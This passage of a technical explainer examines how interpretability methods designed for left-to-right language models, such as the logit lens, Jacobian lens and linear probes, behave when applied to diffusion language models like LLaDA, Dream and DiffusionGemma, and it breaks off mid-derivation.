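# Interpretability tools built for next-token prediction, applied to diffusion language models

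## How does a denoising model produce text, and what do existing interpretability tools take for granted?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (whole words or fragments of words). Nearly all the models in wide use are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right and predict each token from the tokens before it. Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing its output. Most interpretability tools were developed on autoregressive models. Since 2025, several groups have released large diffusion language models, which start from masked or random tokens and refine many positions together over repeated steps. Both kinds of model use the same underlying network, the transformer, so most of the existing tools will run on a diffusion model.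 Whether their results can be interpreted the same way depends on details of how each kind of model computes.

### The transformer

A transformer takes a row of tokens and keeps one vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each position in the row. At the start this vector comes from an embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: each of its heads (a layer typically has dozens) computes how much every position should take from the others. The second part, a small network called an MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there:

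$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{Attention}_i(h), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{MLP}(h_i)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel between components in different layers, because a late layer can use whatever an early layer added. After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by an output matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The residual stream can be pictured as a grid with one vector for each position at each layer, much as *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) presents it. "Reading an activation" usually means taking the vector from one cell of that grid.

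The description so far leaves open which positions attention can use. Under causal attention, a position can use only itself and earlier positions, while under bidirectional attention it can use every position. The two differ by a mask over the attention weights, which is a tiny change to the code, but most of what follows in this subject results from that difference.

### Autoregressive generation takes many runs too

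An autoregressive model splits the probability of a text of $L$ tokens into a product, with one factor per token:

$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

The model generates text by running over the prompt, picking a token from the logits at the last prompt position, appending that token and running again. Because attention is causal, a new token cannot change any vector to its left. Software therefore stores the attention keys and values from earlier positions, which later positions will need, in a "KV cache", so each new run has to compute only the newest position.

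An autoregressive model computes each token's activations once, from that token and the text before it, and they stay fixed for the rest of the answer, whereas a diffusion model recomputes them at every step from text that has changed in the meantime. This difference matters more than the number of steps, though people often contrast a diffusion model's many steps with an autoregressive model's single pass. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes steering an autoregressive model as one intervention in a left-to-right pass. The description is acceptable shorthand, but an autoregressive model actually needs 128 runs of the network to write 128 tokens, and some diffusion models need far fewer.

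### Training a masked diffusion model

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that they trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its network is close to a standard transformer without the causal restriction. Training takes a passage $x_0$ and draws a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Each token then turns into a special mask token with probability $t$ and independently of the rest. The result, $x_t$, is a text with holes in it: a few holes when $t$ is small, nothing but holes when $t$ is 1. The network receives $x_t$ and predicts the original token at all the holes at once. It learns by minimising

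$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in H} -\log p_\theta(\text{original token at } i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages, masking rates and random masks, and $H$ is the set of masked positions in $x_t$, so only masked tokens count towards the loss. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that the factor $1/t$ compensates for the number of masked tokens. In a passage of 100 tokens, about ten are masked at $t = 0.1$, each with a weight of 10. At $t = 0.9$ about 90 are masked, each with a weight of about 1.1, so the total weight is about 100 in both cases. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so minimizing it fits a model of whole texts. Nie and colleagues contrast this with older masked models such as BERT, which mask a fixed share of the tokens.

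LLaDA produces logits at visible tokens, but this loss doesn't score them. The network also never receives $t$ as an input because, as Nie and colleagues explain, the correct prediction for a masked token depends only on the visible tokens. If the activations carry information about how far generation has progressed, it must come from the text, for example from the number of masks.

### The sampling loop

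To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with a fully masked canvas, the block of positions to fill. Each denoising step lowers the time from $t$ to a smaller value $s$. The network reads the prompt and the whole canvas and predicts a token for every masked position. The sampler then remasks a fraction $s/t$ of those predictions and keeps the rest. In the textbook version, it chooses which ones to remask at random. Nie and colleagues also use low-confidence remasking, which remasks the predictions with the lowest probability. For the instruction-tuned model, they often divide the answer into blocks and denoise the blocks one at a time, from left to right.

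LLaDA's sampler remasks only predictions from the current step. Once a token is left unmasked at the end of a step, the transition rule keeps it in place with probability 1, so remasking cannot revise tokens kept from earlier steps.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer has four positions and three steps. LLaDA's low-confidence schedule aims for $\lfloor 4(1-s) \rfloor$ visible tokens after each step, which gives one, then two, then four. With □ for a mask, a run might go like this:

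| Step | Canvas going in | Text that every position can use | Committed at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ | the prompt | "Paris", third position |
| 2 | □ □ Paris □ | the prompt and "Paris" | the full stop, fourth position |
| 3 | □ □ Paris . | the prompt, "Paris" and the full stop | "It" and "is", first and second positions |

An autoregressive model would write "It", "is", "Paris" and the full stop in that order, running the network once for each. It would have to choose "is" without any later text. In the diffusion example, the network fills in "It" and "is" last, fitting them to "Paris" on their right.

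In the third step the network picks "It" and "is" at the same moment, so neither choice can depend on the other. If "It is Paris." and "Certainly, Paris." were both likely answers, the sampler could end up with half of each. The token "Paris" is final after the first step, but the network recomputes the vector at that position in the second and third steps, with new neighbouring tokens. The prompt's vectors change too, because LLaDA's attention is also bidirectional there. In the second step, even the vector at the question mark can draw on "Paris". The loop stops as soon as "It" and "is" appear, so the network never runs on a canvas that contains them, and the only activations at their positions are those computed for the masks.

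### Three models that differ in more than one way

Most of the interpretability work on diffusion language models uses LLaDA, Dream or DiffusionGemma.

| | LLaDA | Dream | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start | random | Qwen2.5-7B, autoregressive | Gemma 4 26B A4B, autoregressive |
| Noise | mask token | mask token | random tokens |
| Vector that predicts position $i$ | the one at $i$ | the one at $i-1$ | the one at $i$ |
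| Attention within the prompt | bidirectional | bidirectional | causal |
| Can a filled position change? | no | no | yes, until its canvas is finished |
| What one step hands to the next | tokens | tokens | tokens and self-conditioning vectors |

Dream's entry is odd because the model keeps an offset from autoregressive training. An autoregressive model learns to hold at position $i$ the information that predicts position $i+1$. To preserve what Qwen had already learned, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) kept this offset in *Dream 7B*, calling it the shift operation, and trained the model as a masked diffusion model on 580 billion further tokens. As a result, a visible token just before a masked position in Dream carries a trained prediction for that position, whereas a visible token in LLaDA carries no trained prediction.

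Ye and colleagues also changed the loss. They argue that a single masking rate for the whole passage is too crude, because a masked token beside several visible ones is easier to predict than one in the middle of a long masked span. Dream weights the loss on each masked token by summing contributions from the visible tokens, and nearby ones can count for more.

LLaDA and Dream are hard to compare because they differ in training data, loss weights and which vector predicts which token, as well as in starting weights. When a tool gives different readings on the two, Dream's conversion from an autoregressive model is a plausible cause, but the comparison alone can't establish that. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA that was also trained from scratch and beats both models on average.

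The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a more distant case. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemma 4 to denoise canvases of 256 tokens, using less than 10% of the original model's training-token budget. Training replaces some tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of a mask, so nothing marks which positions are corrupted. The network must use context to distinguish the corrupted tokens from the correct ones, and the loss covers every position instead of only the corrupted ones.

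Its sampler selects tokens by entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. At each step, the model draws a token for every position, and the sampler accepts positions in order of increasing entropy until a small budget runs out. It fills the remaining positions with new random tokens. The process stops after at most 48 steps, or sooner if the average entropy is very low and the top guesses have stopped changing. In practice, it takes about 12 steps. Each step also passes on a self-conditioning signal, a set of vectors built from the previous token probabilities.

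*One Block Ahead* (2026) points out that a token's acceptance holds for only one step, and no position is final until the sampler commits the whole block. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* gives this ability to revise tokens as the reason for moving away from masks, since a masked model cannot correct a word after filling it in, even if the words around it turn out differently. DiffusionGemma seems to make real use of this ability. When a simulation in *RES* (2026) froze each token as soon as the sampler accepted it, quality fell much faster as the sampler accepted tokens more liberally. That result comes from looser settings than the default, so it may overstate how much revision matters at the default setting.

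When a canvas is finished, DiffusionGemma encodes it with causal attention, appends it to the prompt, and starts a new canvas. Because the encoding is causal, the new canvas doesn't change the earlier vectors, so the model can keep a KV cache for everything before the current canvas. LLaDA has no such cache because its attention is fully bidirectional, and any change to the canvas can alter every vector, including the prompt's.

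DiffusionGemma is autoregressive from one canvas to the next and a diffusion model within each. Its weights also work in the original Gemma 4 architecture, generating one token at a time. Run this way, the model scores between DiffusionGemma in its normal mode and Gemma 4. Interpretability researchers can therefore compare the two modes using the same weights, which removes at least the differences in training that confound the comparison between LLaDA and Dream.

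### How many activations there are to read

If we record one vector per position and layer, a 32-layer autoregressive model gives 128 × 32 = 4,096 vectors for a 128-token answer. A diffusion model of the same depth, such as LLaDA 8B, gives a new set of vectors at every denoising step, so a 128-step run gives 128 × 32 × 128 = 524,288.

So many steps is realistic, since Dream's own evaluations use one step per new token, according to *Reviser* (2026). Nie and colleagues used half as many steps as tokens when they tested answer lengths, which would lower the figure to 262,144. DiffusionGemma takes about a dozen steps, so it has about twelve sets of activations for each canvas position.

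These counts also leave out the prompt. A 100-token prompt adds 3,200 readings in an autoregressive model of the same depth as LLaDA. LLaDA recomputes the prompt at every step, so the same prompt adds 409,600 readings over 128 steps.

In an autoregressive model, "the activation of this word at layer 16" specifies one vector. In LLaDA, the same description matches 128 vectors, and the researcher has to choose among them. Some come from before the word appeared, when its position held a mask, and the rest come from afterwards.

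### Five assumptions

Interpretability tools for autoregressive models rely on the following assumptions, usually implicitly. Each is true or nearly true of an autoregressive transformer, so researchers had little reason to question it.

1. A position's vector predicts the next token. The logit lens, which passes a middle layer's vector through the output matrix to obtain token scores, depends on this for its meaning.
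2. Each position has one set of activations. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test activations for a given piece of information, normally take one example per token. So do sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features.
3. Information flows only rightward. Circuit analysis, the search for the components and connections that together produce a behaviour, uses this to rule connections out.
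4. The last prompt token summarises the prompt. Researchers often go to that position to find a steering direction, a vector that changes a behaviour when they add or remove it.
5. Text order is the order of computation. Token attribution, which gives each token a share of the responsibility for an output token, looks for causes to the left of their effects.

*LLMs Explain't* (2026) identifies two further assumptions in work on ordinary transformers: that the vector at a position in a deep layer still represents the word that was input there, and that attention weights show which words matter to which. Recent analyses dispute both, so a tool that gives nonsense on LLaDA may be failing for reasons unrelated to denoising. Testing it on a comparable autoregressive model is the obvious way to find out.

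*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the logit lens as showing what the model would predict at a given layer if later layers added nothing. In an autoregressive model, that prediction is always for the next position. Dream also predicts the next position, but LLaDA predicts the token at the position itself. Applying the usual labels to LLaDA therefore puts every reading off by one, and the mistake may not be obvious because neighbouring tokens are often plausible guesses for each other.

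LLaDA reprocesses the full sequence at each step (*Can You Detect the Difference?*, 2025), so each position has a new activation at every step. Wang and colleagues had to account for this when they set out to train sparse autoencoders. For an autoregressive model, they could collect activations from complete text. In a diffusion model, the activation at a given word depends on how much of the passage is masked and whether that word is masked, so they first had to decide which activations to collect.

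Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) says it suits autoregressive models well partly because information flows rightward, which lets researchers trace how earlier tokens shape later predictions. Among 128 positions, causal attention allows 8,256 pairs of sender and receiver (counting each position's link to itself), while bidirectional attention allows 16,384. Doubling the pairs within one layer would be manageable, but a path can now also run leftward in one layer and rightward in the next, then continue through the tokens that one denoising step leaves for the following one. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) notes that later words on DiffusionGemma's canvas can influence earlier ones without leaving a trace in the finished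 text.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that models use the leftward route. Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the line after it or the line before it, over 496 pairs of lines. GPT-4o scored 82.7% forwards and 34.3% backwards, while LLaDA scored 48.8% and 42.4%. LLaDA's gap is smaller mostly because it did much worse forwards, and its backward score is only modestly higher than the 38.0% of Qwen2.5 7B. Still, LLaDA's two scores are far closer together than those of either autoregressive model.

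Causal attention makes the last prompt token special. It is the only prompt position that can use the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first word of the answer from its vector, so the information needed for that word has to reach it. *MicroLens* (2026) cites earlier work in which attention moves facts about the subject of a sentence to the last token at particular layers, and reports observing the same "handoff" directly. LLaDA has no such reason to gather information in one position, because every position can use the whole prompt and the first word of the answer is predicted from its own position on the canvas. In DiffusionGemma, the last prompt token is still the only prompt position that can use the whole prompt, but the model doesn't predict any canvas word from it.

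LLaDA's training doesn't favor any order of computation. Nie and colleagues note that its loss is mathematically equivalent to the average loss of a model that predicts the tokens in every possible order. The sampler sets the decoding order only when the model is in use, and that order can greatly affect accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned LLaDA scored 72.0% when the sampler remasked at random, but 12.9% when it kept the most confident predictions anywhere in the 512-token answer. Fine-tuning had padded short answers with end-of-text markers, and confidence-first sampling put too many of them into the output. Applying the confidence rule inside blocks of 32 tokens, one block after another, brought the score to 73.8%. With these blocks, the order of computation matches text order from block to block but not inside a block, much as it does across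 and within DiffusionGemma's canvases.

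## What does the logit lens show at a masked position?

The logit lens needs no training, so it is easy to try on a new model. The writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for autoregressive models. After its last layer, a transformer normalises each residual vector and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$; the lens does the same to a vector from an earlier layer. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) writes out the difference. If $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_k(h_k)$ is what layer $k$ adds, then

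$$\text{model's logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big), \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The lens drops the whole sum, which is everything the remaining layers would have contributed.

In an autoregressive model, the vector at a position starts out encoding little more than the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. Each layer adds to the same running sum, so a vector from the middle often resembles the final one closely enough for $W_U$ to decode it. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) describes the middle layers as holding increasingly refined predictions of upcoming tokens. In its example, layers 5 to 15 establish the general meaning and layers 20 to 30 determine the exact word.

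Early and late layers may not use the same coordinates, and early readings are often nonsense. A variant, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction for each layer before $W_U$, which gives better-calibrated readings. Even clear readings have limits, because later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top token (*PatchLens*, 2026).

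The logit lens can be used on models with bidirectional attention. BERT uses context on both sides, and its output layer turns the vector at a masked position into scores for the missing word. That word is therefore the target when the lens is applied to a vector from one of BERT's middle layers. *Can You Detect the Difference?* likens LLaDA to BERT in this respect. The difficulties in a diffusion model come from which word is the target, what the position contains at the start, and how often the model recomputes it.

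### Readings in the wrong place

A short example shows how much it matters that LLaDA's prediction for a masked token sits at the token's own position, while Dream's sits one position to the left. Given "The quick brown fox jumps" and eight masks, LLaDA's base model correctly predicts "over", "the", "lazy" and "dog" at the first four masks in its first run. At the visible word "jumps", its top token is "jumps" again. Labels made for an autoregressive model assign each of these readings to the next position:

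| | First mask | Second mask | Third mask | Fourth mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | over | the | lazy | dog |
| LLaDA's readings, labelled correctly | over | the | lazy | dog |
| The same readings with autoregressive labels | jumps | over | the | lazy |

The mislabelled version gets none of the four words right. A researcher who measured only the share of correct readings could conclude that LLaDA's activations hold no readable prediction, even though only the labels are wrong.

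The opposite mistake, reading Dream by LLaDA's convention, is more tempting because it produces an interesting result. Suppose Dream has to fill the gap in "about a □ pig" with "Guinea". Dream predicts "Guinea" from the vector at "a", so someone who expects LLaDA's convention would find "Guinea" one position too early and might take it as evidence that the model moves information leftward.

Researchers can catch both mistakes at the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own output. If the sampler takes the most probable token, the last-layer readings should match the tokens it commits at that step. If they match only after a shift of one position, the labels are wrong.

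### Starting from a mask

Every masked position starts from the same vector, the embedding of the mask token, so the early layers have no input word to work on. The positions become different only as attention brings in context.

LLaDA's early readings are roughly what one would expect from this. In the "quick brown fox" example, the top token at layer 5 was "awaited" at the first two masks and "blockList" at the other six. Sensible words appeared only around layer 25 of 32. In a test with a single mask, the answer also appeared only in the last few layers, so the delay may not be due to the model having to guess eight words at once.

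DiffusionGemma's canvas uses random tokens instead of masks, so an early logit lens reading may reflect a word unrelated to the answer.

### One word, several steps

A diffusion model recomputes its activations at every denoising step, so the lens gives a new column of readings at each step. The table below follows the second position of the answer to "What is the capital of France?", which ends up as "is". The canvases come from the earlier example, and the readings are invented for illustration.

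| Layer | Step 1: □ □ □ □ | Step 2: □ □ Paris □ | Step 3: □ □ Paris . |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | nonsense | nonsense | nonsense |
| 20 | nonsense | "city" | "was" |
| 26 | "capital" | "capital" | "is" |
| 32 | "capital" | "is" | "is" |

Each column shows how the reading changes across layers in a single run of the network, on fixed text. Along a row the text changes between steps, so a new reading may reflect a newly committed word elsewhere on the canvas. The model arrives at "is" by layer 26 at the third step, but not at the second. At the second step "is" is already the top prediction at the last layer, but the sampler remasks it because the full stop has higher confidence. In Dream, the grid for this word would come from the vectors one position to the left.

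Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, measured grids of this kind on four diffusion models. For every layer and step they took the top token at each position and checked whether it matched the token in the finished text. These are the percentages of matches for MDLM, a masked diffusion model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, which they call blocks:

| Denoising step | Block 0 | Block 5 | Block 8 | Block 11 |
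|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.02 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 11.3 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 60.1 |
| 127 (last) | 20.9 | 54.9 | 77.4 | 86.9 |

Agreement rises with depth and with the number of steps, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model needs both. But the table mixes masked and visible positions, and at a visible position the model only has to reproduce a token already in its input. When they separated the two, agreement at visible positions exceeded 80% from block 5 onwards. This seems inconsistent with the 54.9% in the table, since few masks should remain by the last step.

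At masked positions, agreement at block 11 rose from 3.6% at the start to 53.1% at the end. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the model increasingly planning the tokens it has yet to fill in. But the rise seems to be sufficiently explained by the fact that a missing word is easier to predict when most of the surrounding text is in place, since block 11 is the last layer and the lens there gives the model's actual prediction. Evidence of planning would have to come from a position where the lens shows the word the model eventually fills in before the context makes that word obvious.

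MDLM also shows that a lens has to include the whole output layer. Unlike LLaDA, MDLM receives the noise level as an input, and its output layer uses it to adjust the residual vector before producing scores. When Zhou and colleagues multiplied the vectors by $W_U$ without this adjustment, agreement never exceeded about 8%, compared with 87% when they included it. They conclude that the middle layers are essentially unreadable without the noise level. But the unadjusted lens also fails at the last layer, where the model itself produces the right token, so much of the gap comes from leaving out part of the output layer.

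In the larger models, agreement with the final text appeared abruptly, at layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with the gradual rise in MDLM and in SEDD, another 124-million-parameter diffusion model. They attribute the difference to size, but the small models also have fewer layers and different training data. In addition, the gradual pattern in MDLM was measured with a lens that included the noise adjustment.

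It is also unclear whether LLaDA arrives at its prediction only at layer 26 or already represents it in earlier layers, in coordinates that $W_U$ cannot decode. The logit lens gives the same result either way.

In Dream, agreement at visible positions peaked at 97.6% at step 32 of 64 and then, oddly, fell to 66.4% at the last step. Zhou and colleagues think this happens because nearly complete texts lie outside what the model saw in training. The drop may also occur because Dream's loss is computed only on masked tokens, so training doesn't directly keep its predictions for visible tokens accurate.

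### Reading single components

The lens can also read the output of one attention head or one MLP instead of the whole residual stream. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did this for two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA, a masked diffusion model that other researchers had made from it. Each diffusion model shares its parent's vocabulary, so the readings are in the same terms. For component $c$, position $t$ and denoising step $s$, they computed

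$$z^{(c,t,s)} = W_U^{\top}\, h^{(c,t,s)}$$

and looked at the tokens with the highest scores. They applied this to the 100 components that mattered most for each task according to their circuit comparison.

One task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to", where the answer is "Mary". For each pair of models, Kong and colleagues used 500 prompts that both models answered correctly. They took each component's top ten tokens and measured four things. The first is the share of those tokens that are person names. The second, the name advantage, is how far the names outscore the other tokens, calculated as the difference between the logarithms of their average exponentiated scores. The third, the logit gap, is the difference between the top two scores. The fourth is entropy, which is low when one token scores far above the rest and high when the scores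 are nearly equal.

| | Qwen2.5 | Dream | LLaMA-2 | DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names among the top ten tokens | 7.9% | 13.2% | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Name advantage (median) | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Logit gap (median) | 2.12 | not reported | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Entropy (median) | 0.97 | not reported | 1.81 | 2.01 |

Names appear more often in the diffusion models' lists but stand out less from the other tokens. Several of Qwen's attention heads strongly promote a name such as "Dan" or "Ben". Two of Dream's most important MLPs instead promote "Browser" and "Kremlin", which don't help identify who received the toy. Kong and colleagues conclude that the autoregressive models rely on a few specialised components, while the diffusion models spread the evidence over many.

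On two further tasks, the average logit gap fell much more from Qwen to Dream than from LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA. In one task, the model has to produce a year later than a given year, and in the other, it has to fill in a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

| Average logit gap | Qwen2.5 | Dream | LLaMA-2 | DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 3.107 | 0.085 | 0.106 | 0.037 |
| Missing phrase | 3.050 | 0.042 | 0.100 | 0.076 |

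LLaMA-2 is autoregressive, but its gaps are much closer to the diffusion models' than to Qwen's. Qwen is the outlier on these tasks, and a few components may account for much of its average. Its layer 26 MLP has a mean logit of 198 on the year task, while the largest value among Dream's representative components is 54.

The formula also has no normalisation step, so doubling the length of a component's vector doubles its logit gap without changing which tokens it favours. A smaller gap in Dream could mean that its components are less specialised, or just that they write smaller vectors. Kong and colleagues say they use the readings "not as calibrated predictions or basis-invariant evidence". In their view, a component's alignment with "Mary" does not show that it predicts "Mary".

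These figures give little information about how readings develop during denoising. The name task has only one token to fill in, so Kong and colleagues ran the diffusion models for a single step. The year task took two steps and the missing phrase three or four, but the summary figures don't separate the steps.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that deals with the problem of coordinates. Instead of assuming that a middle layer already uses the output layer's coordinates, they estimate how a change in the middle layer affects the end of the network. The tool for this is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in one vector moves when each number in another vector changes slightly. For each layer they averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over starting positions $t$,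 and over final positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary logit lens followed by a softmax. The Jacobian lens adds an average, linear approximation of the later layers, which the logit lens skips.

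Because the average includes later positions, the lens shows words that an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Readings from the first third of the layers were still mostly noise, and those from the last few layers switched to the next token. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

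Averaging comes at a price. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them, and they show this happening in four open models. They then work out what the average favours. The strength of its leading direction is

$$\sigma_1(J) = \max_{\|v\|=1}\; \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

For a direction $v$ in the middle layer, $a$ is the average size of its effect on the final layer. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is close to 1 when the effect is similar at different distances along the text, and $\rho_c$ is close to 1 when it is similar in different contexts. A lasting property, such as a document's topic, scores high on this measure, while one that changes from word to word, such as part of speech, scores low even if the model depends on it.

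The condition $t' \ge t$ comes from causal attention. As *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains in adapting the lens to models that handle images and text, the final state at a position cannot depend on anything to its right, so the Jacobian towards earlier positions is zero. On a diffusion canvas it generally isn't zero, and the natural replacement is an average over every pair of canvas positions:

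$$J_\ell^{\text{canvas}} = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\in\text{canvas},\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This changes how the lens weights information as well as which information it includes. On a canvas of 256 tokens, 32,896 of the 65,536 pairs have $t' \ge t$. If a direction affects all later positions equally and has no effect on earlier ones, its average effect over the whole canvas is about half its average over later positions alone, while a direction that acts equally both ways has the same average in both cases. By Ostrow and colleagues' analysis, a canvas lens should therefore put relatively more weight on information that the model spreads in both directions.

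Researchers tested how well the lens transfers from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma. Using general text from WikiText, they fitted one lens on Gemma 4, one on DiffusionGemma with causal attention and one on DiffusionGemma with bidirectional attention. The first two average over later positions, and the third averages over the whole canvas. They then applied each lens to the activations of both models on problems from Gurnee and colleagues' evaluation, where the model has to work out an intermediate concept. They counted a hit at a layer and position if that concept was among the lens's top 20 tokens.

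Lenses fitted on one model largely worked on the other. In a poetry problem, the rhyme word appeared in the readings of both models a line in advance. The lenses transferred even though the two models' activations for the same inputs become less alike in deeper layers, partly because of the extra training and partly because of the change in attention. Conversion seems to have preserved the directions that lead to particular words, even though the activations otherwise changed considerably. LLaDA was not converted from an autoregressive model, so this result gives little reason to expect a lens from another model to work on it.

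The same researchers looked for concepts that appear before the word that triggers them. On some problems, a position to the left of an operand (the letter or number that the problem operates on) already had that operand among its top five tokens. They reported individual cases, so it isn't clear how common this is.

A word can appear early at a position without attention to the words to its right, because an autoregressive model can also predict a word before reaching it, as the rhyme example shows. The operand cases are stronger evidence of such attention if the text to the left gives no clue to the operand. DiffusionGemma's weights also run with causal attention, so one could test this directly by processing the same text in both modes and checking whether the early reading disappears when the position can no longer use the words to its right.

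## What can linear probes read, and does it depend on the denoising step?

The logit lens can only show words from the model's vocabulary. A linear probe can look for any property for which a researcher has labelled examples, such as whether a word is a noun or whether an answer is correct. The researcher runs the model over the examples and saves the vector $h$ from a chosen layer and position. For a yes-or-no property, the probe is usually a logistic regression:

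$$p(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the model's weights. The researcher then tests the probe on examples held back from training. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

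To probe an autoregressive model, the researcher chooses a layer and a token. With a diffusion model, the researcher also chooses a denoising step, which largely determines how much of the sequence is still masked, and whether to probe masked or filled positions. Probing for the same label can test different things at these two kinds of position. For example, a part-of-speech probe mostly tests whether the model recognises the word at a filled position, but at a masked position it tests whether the model can infer what kind of word is missing.

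### Scores at different mask rates

In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a small probing check on LLaDA. They took Chinese-to-English translations in which human annotators had marked the errors, masked 10%, 50% or 90% of the tokens, and saved the vectors at the masked positions. One set of probes predicted the broad lexical class of each masked token. Another used the average of these vectors to predict whether the translation contained a major error.

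| | 10% masked | 50% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the hidden token, linear probe (F1) | 0.830 | 0.611 | 0.244 |
| Class of the hidden token, nonlinear probe (F1) | 0.849 | 0.638 | 0.331 |
| Major error, linear probe (AUC) | 0.659 | 0.652 | 0.523 |
| Major error, nonlinear probe (AUC) | 0.737 | 0.691 | 0.568 |

F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. A probe's score means little unless the mask rate is reported with it. When 90% of a sentence is masked, little is left from which to infer a hidden word, and most of the mistranslated words are hidden too. So the drop in F1 at high mask rates doesn't show that LLaDA stores the information differently there.

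Lu (2026) found much flatter curves in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*. Lu masked 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages, had LLaDA's base model restore them over 32 steps, and probed the final layer at the positions that had started out masked. Accuracy rose only from 57.9% to 60.2% for part of speech and from 13.4% to 15.5% for the exact token. The model could see 60% of each passage from the start, so these results don't show what probes can read from the heavily masked text LLaDA starts with when it generates an answer. The sampler also fills in the masked positions as it runs, so at later steps the probes increasingly read positions where a word is already visible. Some of those words are wrong, but the labels still describe the original text.

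Lu's main probes pooled the vectors from all 32 steps. Training a separate probe for each step gave slightly lower final accuracy (58.6% for part of speech and 14.6% for the exact token), so pooling didn't reduce accuracy here, though it may over a wider range of mask rates. For image diffusion, *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained an independent probe for every noise level.

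The low scores for exact tokens partly reflect the limits of the probe. A third of the test tokens never appeared in its training labels, so it could not predict them correctly, and its accuracy on the rest was 23.4%. In one run, LLaDA's own predictions were correct about 62% of the time for tokens whose prediction never changed after the first step. LLaDA makes those predictions with an output matrix that is also a linear readout of the final-layer vector. For those tokens at least, the vectors probably held far more information about the exact word than Lu's probe extracted.

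### An internal clock

LLaDA and Dream don't receive the noise level as an input, so two groups used probes to test whether such models compute it internally.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small masked diffusion models with attention layers and no MLPs. They fitted a linear probe to predict the fraction of masked tokens in a 512-token text from the vector at a single position. At the input embeddings, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) was about 0, as expected, because one token carries no information about how many others are masked. After the first attention layer, $R^2$ was between 0.82 and 0.91 in all six models, at both masked and visible positions.

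It is easy to see how one attention layer could do this. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ positions, of which $m$ are masked, and $v_j$ is the vector it takes from position $j$. Ignoring any effect of position on these vectors, every mask contributes the same $v_{\text{mask}}$, so the head's output is

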